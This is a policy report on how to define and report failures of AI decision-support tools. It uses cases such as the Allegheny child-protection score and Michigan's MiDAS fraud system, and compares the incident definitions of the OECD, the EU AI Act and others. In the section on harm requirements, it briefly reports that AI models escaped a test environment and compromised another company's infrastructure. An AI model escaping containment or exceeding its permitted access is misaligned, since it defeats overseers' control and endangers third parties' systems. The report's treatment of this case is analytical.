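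Whoever decides which outputs were due should not rely on the system's own estimates. Google's earthquake alert system estimated one aftershock at magnitude 4.13, below its alert threshold of 4.5, and sent no alert. Three other organisations put it at 4.7, 5.3 and 5.9, so by any of their estimates the system had missed an alert.

The fourth method is to publish a coverage rate, the share of places, people or equipment for which the system can produce an output. The rate would have been 3.6% of the original area on Guam, under 20% of aircraft for the Boeing message and about 25% of cameras at Antioch. These figures were available before anyone was hurt. The choice of denominator matters, since a quarter of a school's cameras may cover most of its entrances but hardly any of its cafeteria. Schools have a good reason not to publish a map of unwatched areas, but they could publish the overall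 rate and show the map to staff and inspectors.

### When an abstention should count

Some systems can decline to answer. A face-matching program might return "no reliable result" for a blurred photograph and pass the photograph to an examiner. This is often the best output. If the person reviewing a case always decides correctly, referral is the best choice whenever it does less harm than the expected harm of either staying silent or issuing an alert. For example, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and a referral is one-fifth as bad as a false alarm, a gun detector should refer every case in which the probability of a gun is between 0.2% and 80%.

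Reporting every abstention as a failure would be a mistake because it would encourage providers to make their models guess, turning visible gaps into misses and false alarms that are harder to find. But ignoring abstentions would let a provider raise its reported accuracy by having the system refuse difficult cases, so an accuracy figure means little without the abstention rate. Suppose a system is right in 99% of 900 easy cases and 60% of 100 hard ones, or about 95% overall. If it abstains on the hard ones, the provider can advertise 99%.

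Abstentions should count as a failure when their rate exceeds the provider's stated rate by more than chance would explain. If the stated rate is 5%, a police force that runs 1,000 searches should expect about 50 abstentions, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 90 would be strong evidence that something had changed. Four abstentions in 40 searches would not be strong evidence, because a system with a 5% abstention rate would produce at least that many about 14% of the time. A force with so few searches would need to pool its figures with those of similar users.

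An abstention can also fail because nobody takes over the case. "No reliable result" is a usable output only if it reaches someone who can decide in time. If the program refers a photograph on Friday night to a queue that no examiner opens until Monday, and officers needed an answer within the hour, that case is a null output even if the overall rate of null outputs is low. To detect this, the deployer has to log when the system abstained, who accepted the case and when, and how long the decision could wait.

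## Outputs that depart from expert judgement

An expert departure is an output that differs from what qualified people judge correct in the same case. An output can meet this definition even if the system produced it on time, and even if the experts are wrong.

Suppose a risk tool scores a family as high risk, but an experienced social worker sees no reason to visit. There are four possible explanations:

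- The system is wrong, for instance because it used another family's file.
- The social worker is wrong, for instance because they overlooked an old report that the tool took into account.
- Experts disagree among themselves, and another social worker would have sided with the tool.
- The tool and the social worker are answering different questions.

An output can be mistaken for an error when the tool predicts something other than what the experts have to decide. Staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a complaint deserves an investigation. They use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that predicts how likely a child is to end up in foster care within two years. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that staff often decline to investigate older children with very high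 scores, because the complaints "do not feel like abuse/neglect". These children score highly because they have a long history with child-protection services, and hospital data confirm that they face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. A high score may therefore correctly indicate that a child is in danger, even if the staff are right that investigating the parents is the wrong kind of help.

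### Agreement beyond chance

It is hard to interpret a disagreement between a system and an expert without knowing how often experts disagree with one another. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two assessors agree. But two assessors who both say "no" most of the time will often agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

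Kappa is 1 when the assessors always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. In an invented example, a risk tool and a social worker each assess the same 100 reports about children.

| | Worker: investigate | Worker: don't investigate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: investigate | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Tool: don't investigate | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 reports. Each recommends investigating 30% of the reports, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 9 investigations (30% × 30%) and 49 decisions not to investigate (70% × 70%), or 58 reports in total. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

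If two experienced social workers also reach 0.52 when they assess these reports separately, the tool differs from a social worker about as much as a colleague would, and its 20 departures are little reason to suspect a fault. If they reach 0.90, the tool differs from a social worker more than a colleague would, although the tool could still be the one that is right.

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend first comparing experts with one another. Several experts apply the same criteria to the same cases without seeing the AI's output or one another's answers. This method also works outside medicine. In one audit they cite, three urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's accuracy depended on which urologist's answers were treated as correct.

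A high rate of agreement can also hide serious failures. Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed an example in which two AI systems assess 100 notes, five of them unsafe, and each system agrees with clinicians on 95. One system misses all five unsafe notes, while the other catches all five and gives five false alarms. Kappa is 0 for the first and about 0.64 for the second. Kappa does not show which kind of error is more common, so anyone who reports it should also publish the four counts used to calculate it.

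Disagreement between experts means different things depending on the question. If two social workers disagree about whether a file mentions an earlier stay in foster care, one of them has made a mistake, and a third person can settle it by reading the file. If they disagree about whether the family needs a visit, both may have good reasons, and it is fairer to check whether the tool's answer is within the range of theirs.

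### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

A technical fault in the Allegheny tool let researchers study how experts respond to wrong scores in real cases, where introducing errors deliberately would be unethical. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared hotline workers' decisions when the score was correct and when it was wrong.

The county introduced the tool in August 2016. Workers saw a score from 1 to 20, along with the caller's account and the family's records. One model estimated the risk that a child would enter foster care, and another estimated the risk of a further report. The tool displayed the highest score that either model gave any child in the case. If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the tool flagged the case for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

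The fault arose because some database queries returned zero instead of the true value, such as for a family's history with child-protection services, so a missing record looked the same as a clean one. De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the scores the workers had seen with correct scores recalculated afterwards. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were wrong enough to add or remove a flag.

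The study covered January 2015 to December 2017, so it included decisions from before the tool existed. It excluded cases without a score, cases that the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation. This left 11,802 hotline reports, with 27,575 records for individual children.

The tool influenced the workers, though they did not follow its scores blindly. Among cases whose correct score called for a flag, they investigated 58% before the tool and 71% afterwards, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

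| Cases after the tool's introduction | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases displayed with a flag | 66% |
| Cases displayed with a flag that the correct score did not call for | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, all other cases | About 30% |

Workers were about twice as likely to have a case with a middling score (11 to 15) investigated when the score was too low. They seem to have chosen these extra investigations well. The county's investigators, who could not see the scores, arranged services for more than half of the families they visited in this group, compared with 15% of those visited in the other cases with middling scores. Workers were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high, and did so noticeably only in the top range.

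These results do not show that workers recognised the faulty scores. Workers could still read the family's records, which contained the information missing from the score, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone who ignored the score and read the file would have produced a similar pattern. The correct score is only what the model should have displayed, and it may itself have been a poor guide to the child's safety. Workers who joined after 2016, or who saw only the score, might have done much worse.

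*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later paper with the same main title, reanalysed the data with regressions. It confirmed that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. It also found slight automation bias (a tendency to follow a system despite evidence against it) when workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a flag.

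The county replaced the tool's first version in November 2018. The second version predicts only foster-care placement, omits data sources that were unstable and takes the current allegation into account, which the staff had asked for. By 2019 the county was also developing automatic checks for sudden changes in the model's inputs, which could detect a large increase in false zeros. In January 2023 the Associated Press (2023) reported that the US Justice Department had been examining the tool over concerns about discrimination against families with disabilities. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that the tool had narrowed the gap in home removal rates between Black and White children by about 1.7 percentage points, or 48%. Two of the three authors had helped to develop the tool. The county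 says on its undated web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that it has used the tool since August 2016 and continues to refine it.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar problem with missing data, but nobody there could correct the results. MiDAS, its computer system for detecting fraud by people claiming unemployment benefit, went online in 2013. It was largely rule-based and did not learn from examples. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) says it was programmed to allow a stop on payments when the agency received conflicting information about a material fact.

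Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that the state reviewed some of them and found 93% of those wrong. According to the Associated Press (2017), this percentage applies to findings the computer made by itself, so it shouldn't be applied to all 53,633 cases. In May 2017 the agency was still reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015, and had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Reports of the number of people wrongly accused range from at least 20,000 (Government Technology, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*) to 40,000 (Bridge Michigan).

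Government Technology traces many of the errors to a fault in importing data, so MiDAS often accused people based on incomplete information. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit alleged that the software also sent questions to online accounts that claimants never checked, then ruled against them when they did not answer.

In Allegheny, a worker could disregard a false zero and read the file, but in Michigan nobody read the file before the accusation went out. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting money from the people affected until agency staff had reviewed each case.

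MiDAS decided some cases by itself, so in those cases it was not a decision-support system. It still matters for reporting because an override log would have been empty for nearly two years while most of the automated findings were wrong. A low override rate is evidence of accuracy only if people review the cases and can disagree with the system.

### Treating every override as a report

One proposal is to treat each override, a decision that goes against a system's recommendation, as an incident report. This would take little extra work because many deployers already record overrides. Allegheny County documents and reviews decisions not to investigate flagged cases, and has added a way for workers to report scores that seem wrong. In a survey in early 2017, nearly three-quarters of its screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did.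 Overrides also usually happen before any harm, while someone has the case open and can say what looks wrong.

The reasons staff give can reveal a weakness in the data. Allegheny County also has a tool that ranks homeless people for housing support, and staff must record why they use an alternative questionnaire. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, found 399 uses of the questionnaire among roughly 2,200 single adults. Many involved people with poor data, for instance because they had not lived in the county consistently. The county's rules required the questionnaire in several of these situations, so staff were not always choosing to disagree with the tool. The higher of the two scores determined a person's priority, so the questionnaire could correct a score that was too low but not one that was too high.

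In the Allegheny hotline data, a single override was only weak evidence that a flag was wrong. Staff overrode 34% of all displayed flags and 43% of the wrong ones, meaning those that the correct score did not call for. An overridden flag was therefore only about 1.26 times as likely to be wrong as a flag picked at random (0.43 / 0.34). If 10% of all flags had been wrong, about 13% of the overridden ones would have been. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that their overrides had not exposed it.

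Override rates also depend on the staff. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers followed the score more closely than senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. As senior staff leave, overrides may become rarer even if the tool does not improve. Busy staff, however, can rely less on the tool. In late 2017 Allegheny's hotline was short-staffed, and workers sorted calls by apparent seriousness before running the tool. Some of the calls they set aside turned out a week or two later to have high scores. An override log would not have captured these decisions, because the workers made them before there was a score to override.

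Overriding also takes effort. Allegheny County requires staff to justify departures from its tool's highest scores in writing, and says it meant this to nudge them towards following those scores. In 2019 it was considering stronger measures to increase agreement with the tool. If managers treat a high override rate as poor performance, staff will override less and the log will look better. A later section covers protection for staff who report.

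A tool meant to improve on expert judgement must sometimes differ from it. Before Allegheny introduced its tool, the county found that staff had declined to investigate 27% of the highest-risk cases and had investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. The county bought the tool to change some of those decisions, so a rule that counted every disagreement as a malfunction would have included the changes the county wanted.

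### How often people override

Recent evidence suggests that overrides are too common to treat each one as an incident. Staff declined to investigate 39% of the cases that the first Allegheny tool flagged over its lifetime. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI in judicial decisions, cites an experiment in which judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool used before trial, 70% of the time and overrode the rest.

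Even the 70% overstates the tool's influence, because judges would have made many of the same decisions anyway. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which the same assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions. It also describes a study from Virginia in which judges used sentencing risk scores less over time and were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores. This leniency is a judgement about punishment and does not imply that the predicted risk was wrong.

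The quality of overrides varies too. *Man and machine* reports that in a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which did not predict pretrial misconduct particularly well. An override log would count overrides based on prejudice the same as good judges' corrections.

Staff sometimes disagree with an output without overriding it. Wildeman and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. A score of 10 out of 20 doesn't point to a particular decision, so staff can think it badly wrong and still have nothing to override. When the caseworkers' decisions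 diverged from the scores, they explained that the algorithm relied too heavily on historical data and lacked context. These explanations may be true, but they could fit almost any disagreement, so a log needs to include the particular fact that the score did not reflect.

Overrides can be part of a system that works well. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) describe a randomised trial with 4,681 participants, in which child-protection teams could consult a risk score for some families but not others. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could consult, although the teams did not follow the scores mechanically. They estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. One likely reason is that the score predicted how much danger a child was in, while the teams also considered whether an investigation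 would help.

### Blind review of a sample

A better rule is to record every override but report only errors that an independent review confirms. It could work like this:

1. The deployer logs each override with the system's output, the inputs it used, the decision and a specific reason.
2. At regular intervals, someone draws a random sample of overrides and another of cases in which staff followed the system.
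3. Two experts assess each case separately, using the information available at the time. They see neither the system's output nor the original decision.
4. Once they have answered, a third person compares their answers with the output and classifies any departure as a system error, a staff error, a reasonable disagreement or a difference in the question.
5. The deployer reports system errors to the provider and the body that collects incidents when several share a likely cause, such as the same missing input or software version. It reports a plain defect, such as a score from the wrong family's file, without waiting for a cluster.

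Reviewers need to judge each case without seeing the AI's answer, which can sway even experts. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. They also recommend checking cases in which the human and the system agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. A later section covers statistical tests for deciding when disagreement has risen enough to matter.

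In an invented example, an agency receives 10,000 recommendations a year and overrides 3,000 of them. Reviewers examine 200 overrides and 200 cases in which staff followed the system.

| | Cases in the year | System errors in the sample of 200 | Estimated errors in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff overrode the system | 3,000 | 40 | 600 |
| Staff followed the system | 7,000 | 6 | 210 |

If the agency reported every override, it would file 3,000 reports, about 2,400 of which would not involve a system error. It would also miss about 210 errors, roughly a quarter of the total. The figure of 210 is uncertain, because six errors in a sample of 200 are compatible with about 100 to 450 in the year, but an override log gives no estimate of missed errors.

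Two experts who each review all 400 cases, at 45 minutes a case, would need 600 hours in total, about a third of one person's working year. A large county could spare the time, but a small charity could not, and it could instead send a few cases to a pool run by the provider or a regulator. A much smaller sample is enough when a system is failing badly. If 93% of MiDAS's automated findings were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have contained about 19 errors, and reviewers with access to the missing data could have found them in a few days.

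Blind review is unreliable when all the experts share a mistaken belief. Allegheny's reviewers might well agree that an older child with a high score did not need an investigation, and record a system error, even though hospital data show that such children are at higher risk. The agency should compare the reviewers' conclusions with later outcomes where it can. Outcomes can mislead too, because help given after a high score may keep a child out of foster care and make the prediction look wrong.

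## Whether an incident requires harm

A blind review may confirm that a risk tool scored a family wrongly and that the social worker was right to override it. Under most definitions, this proven error is not an AI incident, because the override came before any harm. Wei and Heim found that no definition of an AI incident was generally accepted by July 2025, and they did not present their own as ready for use.

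*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) sorts existing definitions of an incident into two groups. Most definitions written for policymakers require actual harm, while some broader ones also include events that could have caused harm. Most false alarms, null outputs and expert departures cause no identifiable harm, so the choice of definition largely determines whether they are entered in a register.

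### The wording of six definitions

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the 2024 definitions of an incident and a hazard. The EU's definition of a serious incident determines what providers must report under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives that database's working definition, and Sidhu and colleagues quote the one used by AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a paper for the research centre CSET, defines a near miss separately.

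| Definition | What has to happen | Link to the AI system | Is harm necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | "an event, circumstance or series of events" | Its development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm | Yes |
| OECD hazard | The same | It "could plausibly lead to" an incident | No |
| EU serious incident | "an incident or malfunctioning" | It "directly or indirectly leads to" harm | Yes: death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights |
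| AI Incident Database | "an alleged harm or near harm event" | The system "is implicated" | No, near harm is enough |
| AIAAIC | "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" as a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" | None in the wording itself | No, potential harm is enough |
| Near miss in Dixon and Frase | An event, circumstance or series of events | It "could have directly or indirectly led to" harm | No, the harm "failed to [occur] by chance or was intercepted" |

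The AI Incident Database requires only an allegation and an "implicated" system, so its editors can list a case before anyone has proved the cause. AIAAIC's words "sudden" and "becomes public" exclude many ordinary failures of decision-support systems, such as months of false alarms at a school entrance or an alert that a guard cancels privately.

Dixon and Frase's example of a near miss is a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other car is at the junction. They use "hazard" to mean an unsafe condition that has not yet produced any event. They would make reporting compulsory for incidents and near misses and voluntary for hazards. The OECD counts near misses as hazards, so a law that used its terms and covered only incidents would exclude the car at the stop sign.

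The term "serious incident" can mislead readers who know aviation, because it can cover a near miss there but not under the EU's AI Act. ATSB's *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* sets out the definitions that Australian investigators used until the end of 2022. Under these, an accident involves death, serious injury or serious damage, while a serious incident involves circumstances that point to an accident. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them.

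California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also define reportable incidents, but they address catastrophic risks from the most advanced general-purpose models, not ordinary decision-support systems.

### How the European Commission reads the EU definition

Under the AI Act, a false alarm or breakdown must be reported only if it leads to one of the listed harms. The European Commission's draft guidance notes that the Act contains no duty to report a mere "incident".

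The causal link can be indirect, as long as the harm would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without the incident or malfunction. This matters for decision-support systems because a person always acts between the output and the harm. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, but the causal link still holds.

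However, the draft excludes incidents that are due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". Omnilert could argue that this exclusion covers the Kenwood principal's overlooking the cancellation, although the Inspector General's findings suggest that the company should have expected that mistake. A provider that has heard of such a mistake once can hardly call it unexpected the next time, but other providers will not hear of it if the first one has no duty to report it. EU medical-device law handles this better because its definition of an incident, which the Commission quotes in a footnote, includes "use-error due to ergonomic features".

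The Commission also reads the part on fundamental rights narrowly. The Act requires "serious" harm to health, property or the environment but omits that word for breaches of rights. The Commission argues that the reporting duty covers only serious incidents, and concludes that an infringement is reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights on a large scale. The OECD's definition of a serious incident requires a "serious" violation of rights but does not mention scale. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024), a legal analysis that predates the draft, took "any" in the Act's definition to mean that each of the four outcomes triggers a notification, with no ranking of severity among them. That reading seems to leave more room for reporting an infringement that affects one person.

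The Commission gives two examples about credit scoring. In one, a lender refuses a loan because of an incorrect flag, which illustrates indirect causation. In the other, a system excludes whole categories of people, such as those living in certain neighbourhoods, which illustrates a reportable infringement. The single refusal passes the causation test but is probably not reportable, because it affects one applicant.

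Another example is a biometric identification system that frequently misidentifies people of some ethnic backgrounds. To show that the errors are frequent, somebody has to count wrong matches and compare groups, and a single police force rarely has enough cases to do this. So the evidence for a reportable pattern has to come from records of individual errors, none of which is reportable on its own. A provider that keeps poor records will find fewer patterns and have less to report.

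If the AI Act's high-risk rules had applied at Kenwood, the handcuffing would probably not have counted as a serious incident. Nobody died or was physically injured, as far as the published accounts show. The draft also counts a serious psychological illness that impairs daily life, but a doctor would need time to diagnose one. The police searched four students, which is not a large scale, and Omnilert could have argued that the principal's mistake fell under the user-error exclusion.

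### What a harm requirement achieves

The Commission defends its narrow reading by arguing that it filters out reports that call for no action. Dixon and Frase similarly worry that reports of mere risks could overwhelm a reporting system.

Near misses from decision-support systems could do the same. According to the students' lawyer, Baltimore County has 12 false gun alerts a day. Each one that a reviewer cancels before anyone acts is arguably a near miss under Dixon and Frase's definition, because it could have led to harm and someone intercepted it. The OECD's monitor, which searches news from around the world, adds between 10 and 30 incidents and hazards a day, and a single school district could supply as many.

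Existing registers exclude some cases. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of reports that built up in the AI Incident Database's review queue because they concerned risks rather than events. In aviation, the Aviation Safety Network's public database leaves out false smoke and fire warnings, although pilots can report these to NASA's confidential system.

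Harm is also easier to verify than a near miss. An injury leaves a medical record and a wrongful arrest leaves a police report, whereas verifying a near miss depends on a claim about what would otherwise have happened. Harms that build up slowly are harder to verify. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children ended up in foster care. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, when the harm ended, and whether to record one incident or one for each family.

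The third advantage of requiring harm is that a report can help a court decide who should pay, because it helps to establish the loss and its cause. Providers can also predict more easily when they must report if the duty depends on a death or an injury. Fining a company for not reporting a near miss would mean punishing a judgement about what might have happened. But a provider that expects a lawsuit has a reason to blame the user in its report, so the connection to liability may make reports less informative.

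### What a harm requirement misses

If incidents are reported only after they cause serious harm, the reports come late. In a hypothetical example, one false gun alert in 2,000 brings armed police to a school, and one in 100 of those responses seriously injures someone. A district with 2,160 false alerts a year would have its first mistaken armed response after about 11 months, on average, but its first serious injury after about 93 years. A country with 100 such districts would have about one serious injury a year. For each injury, there would be about 99 other armed responses that could have served as warnings, and a register that required serious harm would omit them all.

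The organisation that has to report the harm may also be unable to see it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that developers of general-purpose AI see most early signs of danger but cannot tell whether harm followed, while those who could assess the harm never see the event that caused it. In decision support, the early signs are more scattered. A bank's software provider does not see who loses a home after a refused loan, and the applicant may not know that the bank used a score. Automated monitoring only partly helps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

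Whether a failure does harm often depends on luck. The car at the stop sign fails in the same way whether or not another car is crossing. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) make this point about general-purpose AI in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Their example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. That event was reportable under the AI Act, but similar ones in future may not be. It is fair for compensation to depend on luck, since only people who suffer a loss need it, but learning should not, because a harmless failure has the same cause as a harmful one.

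Other EU laws require organisations to report incidents that could cause harm. Under the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, an incident is significant if it has caused severe operational disruption or is "capable of causing" it. The directive on critical entities likewise covers incidents that could significantly disrupt an essential service. These laws show that a legal duty to report can work without confirmed harm, but they cover organisations whose failure could affect many people at once, so they do not show that every school should report every near miss.

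### The 2026 stress test

Gomez and colleagues tested how rules for escalating AI incidents would work on ten documented cases. They first built a framework of eight criteria from AI laws and from practice in fields such as public health and finance. The criteria include whether AI was a causal factor, whether the case shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm was, and whether a near miss exposed a failure that could affect other systems. They applied the criteria to each case using the evidence available at different times, then varied the facts to see when the result would change.

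Five cases ended as "escalate", meaning they needed international coordination. Two ended as "alert", which called for sharing information or offering support, and three as "discard". One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses. The actual harm was low, but it could have been severe if criminals had got in first. Under the near-miss criterion, the case counted as a risk to other systems, which it would not have under a test of actual harm.

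The finding that matters most here is that existing laws mostly wait for confirmed harm even where the danger is visible earlier. Gomez and colleagues propose escalating before harm when three conditions hold together:

- There is little time to intervene.
- Severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts.
- No single organisation can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself.

Their model is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox, however few there are.

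A single false gun alert would fail the second condition, because most such alerts do no serious harm, so by this test it should not trigger urgent notice. A mistaken armed response comes closer to meeting the condition, but even then serious injury is possible rather than likely. The conditions suit rare and extreme dangers and leave open what to do about frequent small failures. The stress test also found that rules that assess each incident by itself miss harms that accumulate, and this finding is more useful for those small failures.

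Ten cases, most of them about general-purpose AI, are weak evidence about school gun detectors or loan scores. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. They also assessed the cases with their own framework, not the EU's definition, so their criticism of the AI Act is based partly on their reading of its text.

The framework discarded a case in which OpenAI's internal systems had flagged a user's violent conversations and the company allegedly did not tell the authorities before that user carried out a school shooting. It did so because the AI had not caused the shooting and was only a possible way of detecting the danger. Gun detectors, flood warnings and child-protection scores all have the same role, so a rule that requires AI to have caused the harm can exclude missed or ignored warnings at the first step.

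### Three harmless failures under each definition

Three invented cases show what the definitions cover when nobody is harmed. In the first, a gun detector mistakes an umbrella for a rifle, and a reviewer cancels the alert before anyone acts. In the second, the detector crashes on a school day and stays down for six hours without anyone knowing, and nobody brings a gun. In the third, a risk tool recommends investigating a family, a social worker overrides it, and it is not yet clear whether the override was correct.

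| Definition | False alarm (umbrella) | Null output (six-hour crash) | Expert departure (override) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | No | No | No |
| OECD hazard | Probably | Probably, since people relied on it | Only if the tool proves wrong |
| EU serious incident | No | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | Only if harm came close | No, there was no near harm | Only if the tool proves wrong and harm came close |
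| AIAAIC | No, it never became public | No, it never became public | No, it never became public |
| Near miss in Dixon and Frase | Probably, the reviewer intercepted it | Doubtful | Only if the tool proves wrong |

It is doubtful that the crash counts as a near miss. As in Dixon and Frase's example of a car driving past a stop sign, only chance prevented harm. But the car failed when it should have stopped, whereas no gun ever came into view of the cameras during the crash. The crash looks more like an unsafe condition, which Dixon and Frase would leave to voluntary reporting. The AI Incident Database has a separate category for such cases, "issues", where harm "has yet to occur or be detected".

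A broader definition would include the override as it stands. Paeth and colleagues mention a proposal to collect "algorithmic troubles", events in which an algorithm makes people anxious or concerned about how it works. This would cover a social worker's doubt, but also a complaint about a correct score from someone who disliked it.

Definitions of an incident can disagree even when someone is harmed. The handcuffing at Kenwood fits the OECD's definition, which includes rights violations of any scale, but it probably does not fit the EU's. A student died at Antioch, but both definitions require the missing alert to have contributed to the death, and this is doubtful given how quickly the shooting ended. The AI Incident Database requires only that the system be "implicated", so its editors could list the case without deciding whether the missing alert contributed.

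### A narrow class and a wide one

A scheme could use different definitions for different purposes, requiring urgent notice of a narrow class of events and routine records of a much wider one. Several proposals already take this approach, although they divide the events differently. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a suggestion that companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but could choose whether to report near misses and operational failures. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo by the US advocacy group ARI, proposes a voluntary government database that would accept hazards as well as incidents. Dixon and Frase would make reporting near misses compulsory too.

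If reporting were voluntary, most of the wide class would probably be lost, since few US railways joined even a confidential programme. Requiring a separate report for each near miss would create the flood of reports that the Commission fears. It would be better to require deployers to log every false alarm, null output and override, whatever its consequences, but to send in only totals at intervals. Much of the logging is already automatic, because the software has to store an alert to deliver it. Staff would have to add the ground truth, which nobody can reconstruct a year later.

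The narrow class should include serious harm and a short list of events that count even without it. The list might contain an armed police response to a false alert, the unannounced loss of a warning that people rely on, and a decision about one person based on another's file. Each could cause serious harm if it happened again, which is close to the FDA's test for medical devices. Each is also a matter of fact, so a school district would find it harder to dispute that armed officers came than that a false alert nearly injured a student.

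Europe has part of this arrangement for general-purpose models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, reports on serious incidents should include related patterns that the provider has found, such as "individual or aggregate data on near misses". But the provider has to share this information only after a serious incident, so it can be used to explain the harm but comes too late to prevent it.

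With two classes of report, a deployer that wants to avoid attention will classify urgent events as routine. A regulator could check for this by comparing a sample of routine records with police reports or complaints. A worse danger is that nobody reads the routine records. On Guam, evaluators noted that altitude warnings were blocked, but nobody fixed the problem before the crash. Each deployer would need a named person who reviews the log and has the authority to move an entry into the urgent class.

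Repeated failures do not each need a full log entry. The AI Incident Database calls an incident a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known one. A school could likewise keep one entry for umbrellas that its detector mistakes for rifles, and add the date, camera and outcome of each repeat. It would still have to describe the first case properly and start a new entry when the cause appeared to be different.

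## Thresholds for single events, counts and rates

A false gun alert that brings armed police to a school can justify a report by itself. The alerts that reviewers cancel within minutes are too minor to report one by one, but a district can have too many of them, and a reporting scheme has to say how many that is. Reporting thresholds come in four kinds:

- A severity threshold makes a report due after a single event that is bad enough, such as an injury.
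- A count threshold makes a report due after a set number of events in a period, such as seven false alarms in a week.
- A rate threshold makes a report due when failures exceed a set share of the opportunities for them, such as 5% of alerts.
- A trend threshold makes a report due when failures rise above their expected level by more than chance would explain.

| Threshold | False alarms | Null outputs | Expert departures |
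|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Covers an armed response, but not an alert that a reviewer cancels | Covers an outage that leads to an injury, but not one that nobody notices | Covers serious harm after a wrong score, but not a wrong score that staff override |
| Count | Covers a burst at one site, but not a small site where most alerts are false | Covers repeated crashes, but treats one long outage as a single event | Covers a month with many overrides, which may only have been a busy month |
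| Rate | Covers a system that is often wrong, if someone has established the ground truth | Covers a system that is often unavailable | Covers frequent errors, if someone has reviewed a sample |
| Trend | Covers a system that gets worse, but not one that was always bad | Covers a rise in timeouts, but not a function that never worked | Covers new disagreement after an update, but not a long-standing bias |

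For null outputs, a scheme should count the hours without coverage as well as the number of events. Otherwise the altitude warning on Guam, which was blocked for 30 months, would count as only one event. A trend threshold would not have helped with Boeing's missing message, because most of the aircraft lacked the message when airlines began flying them, so the failure rate never rose.

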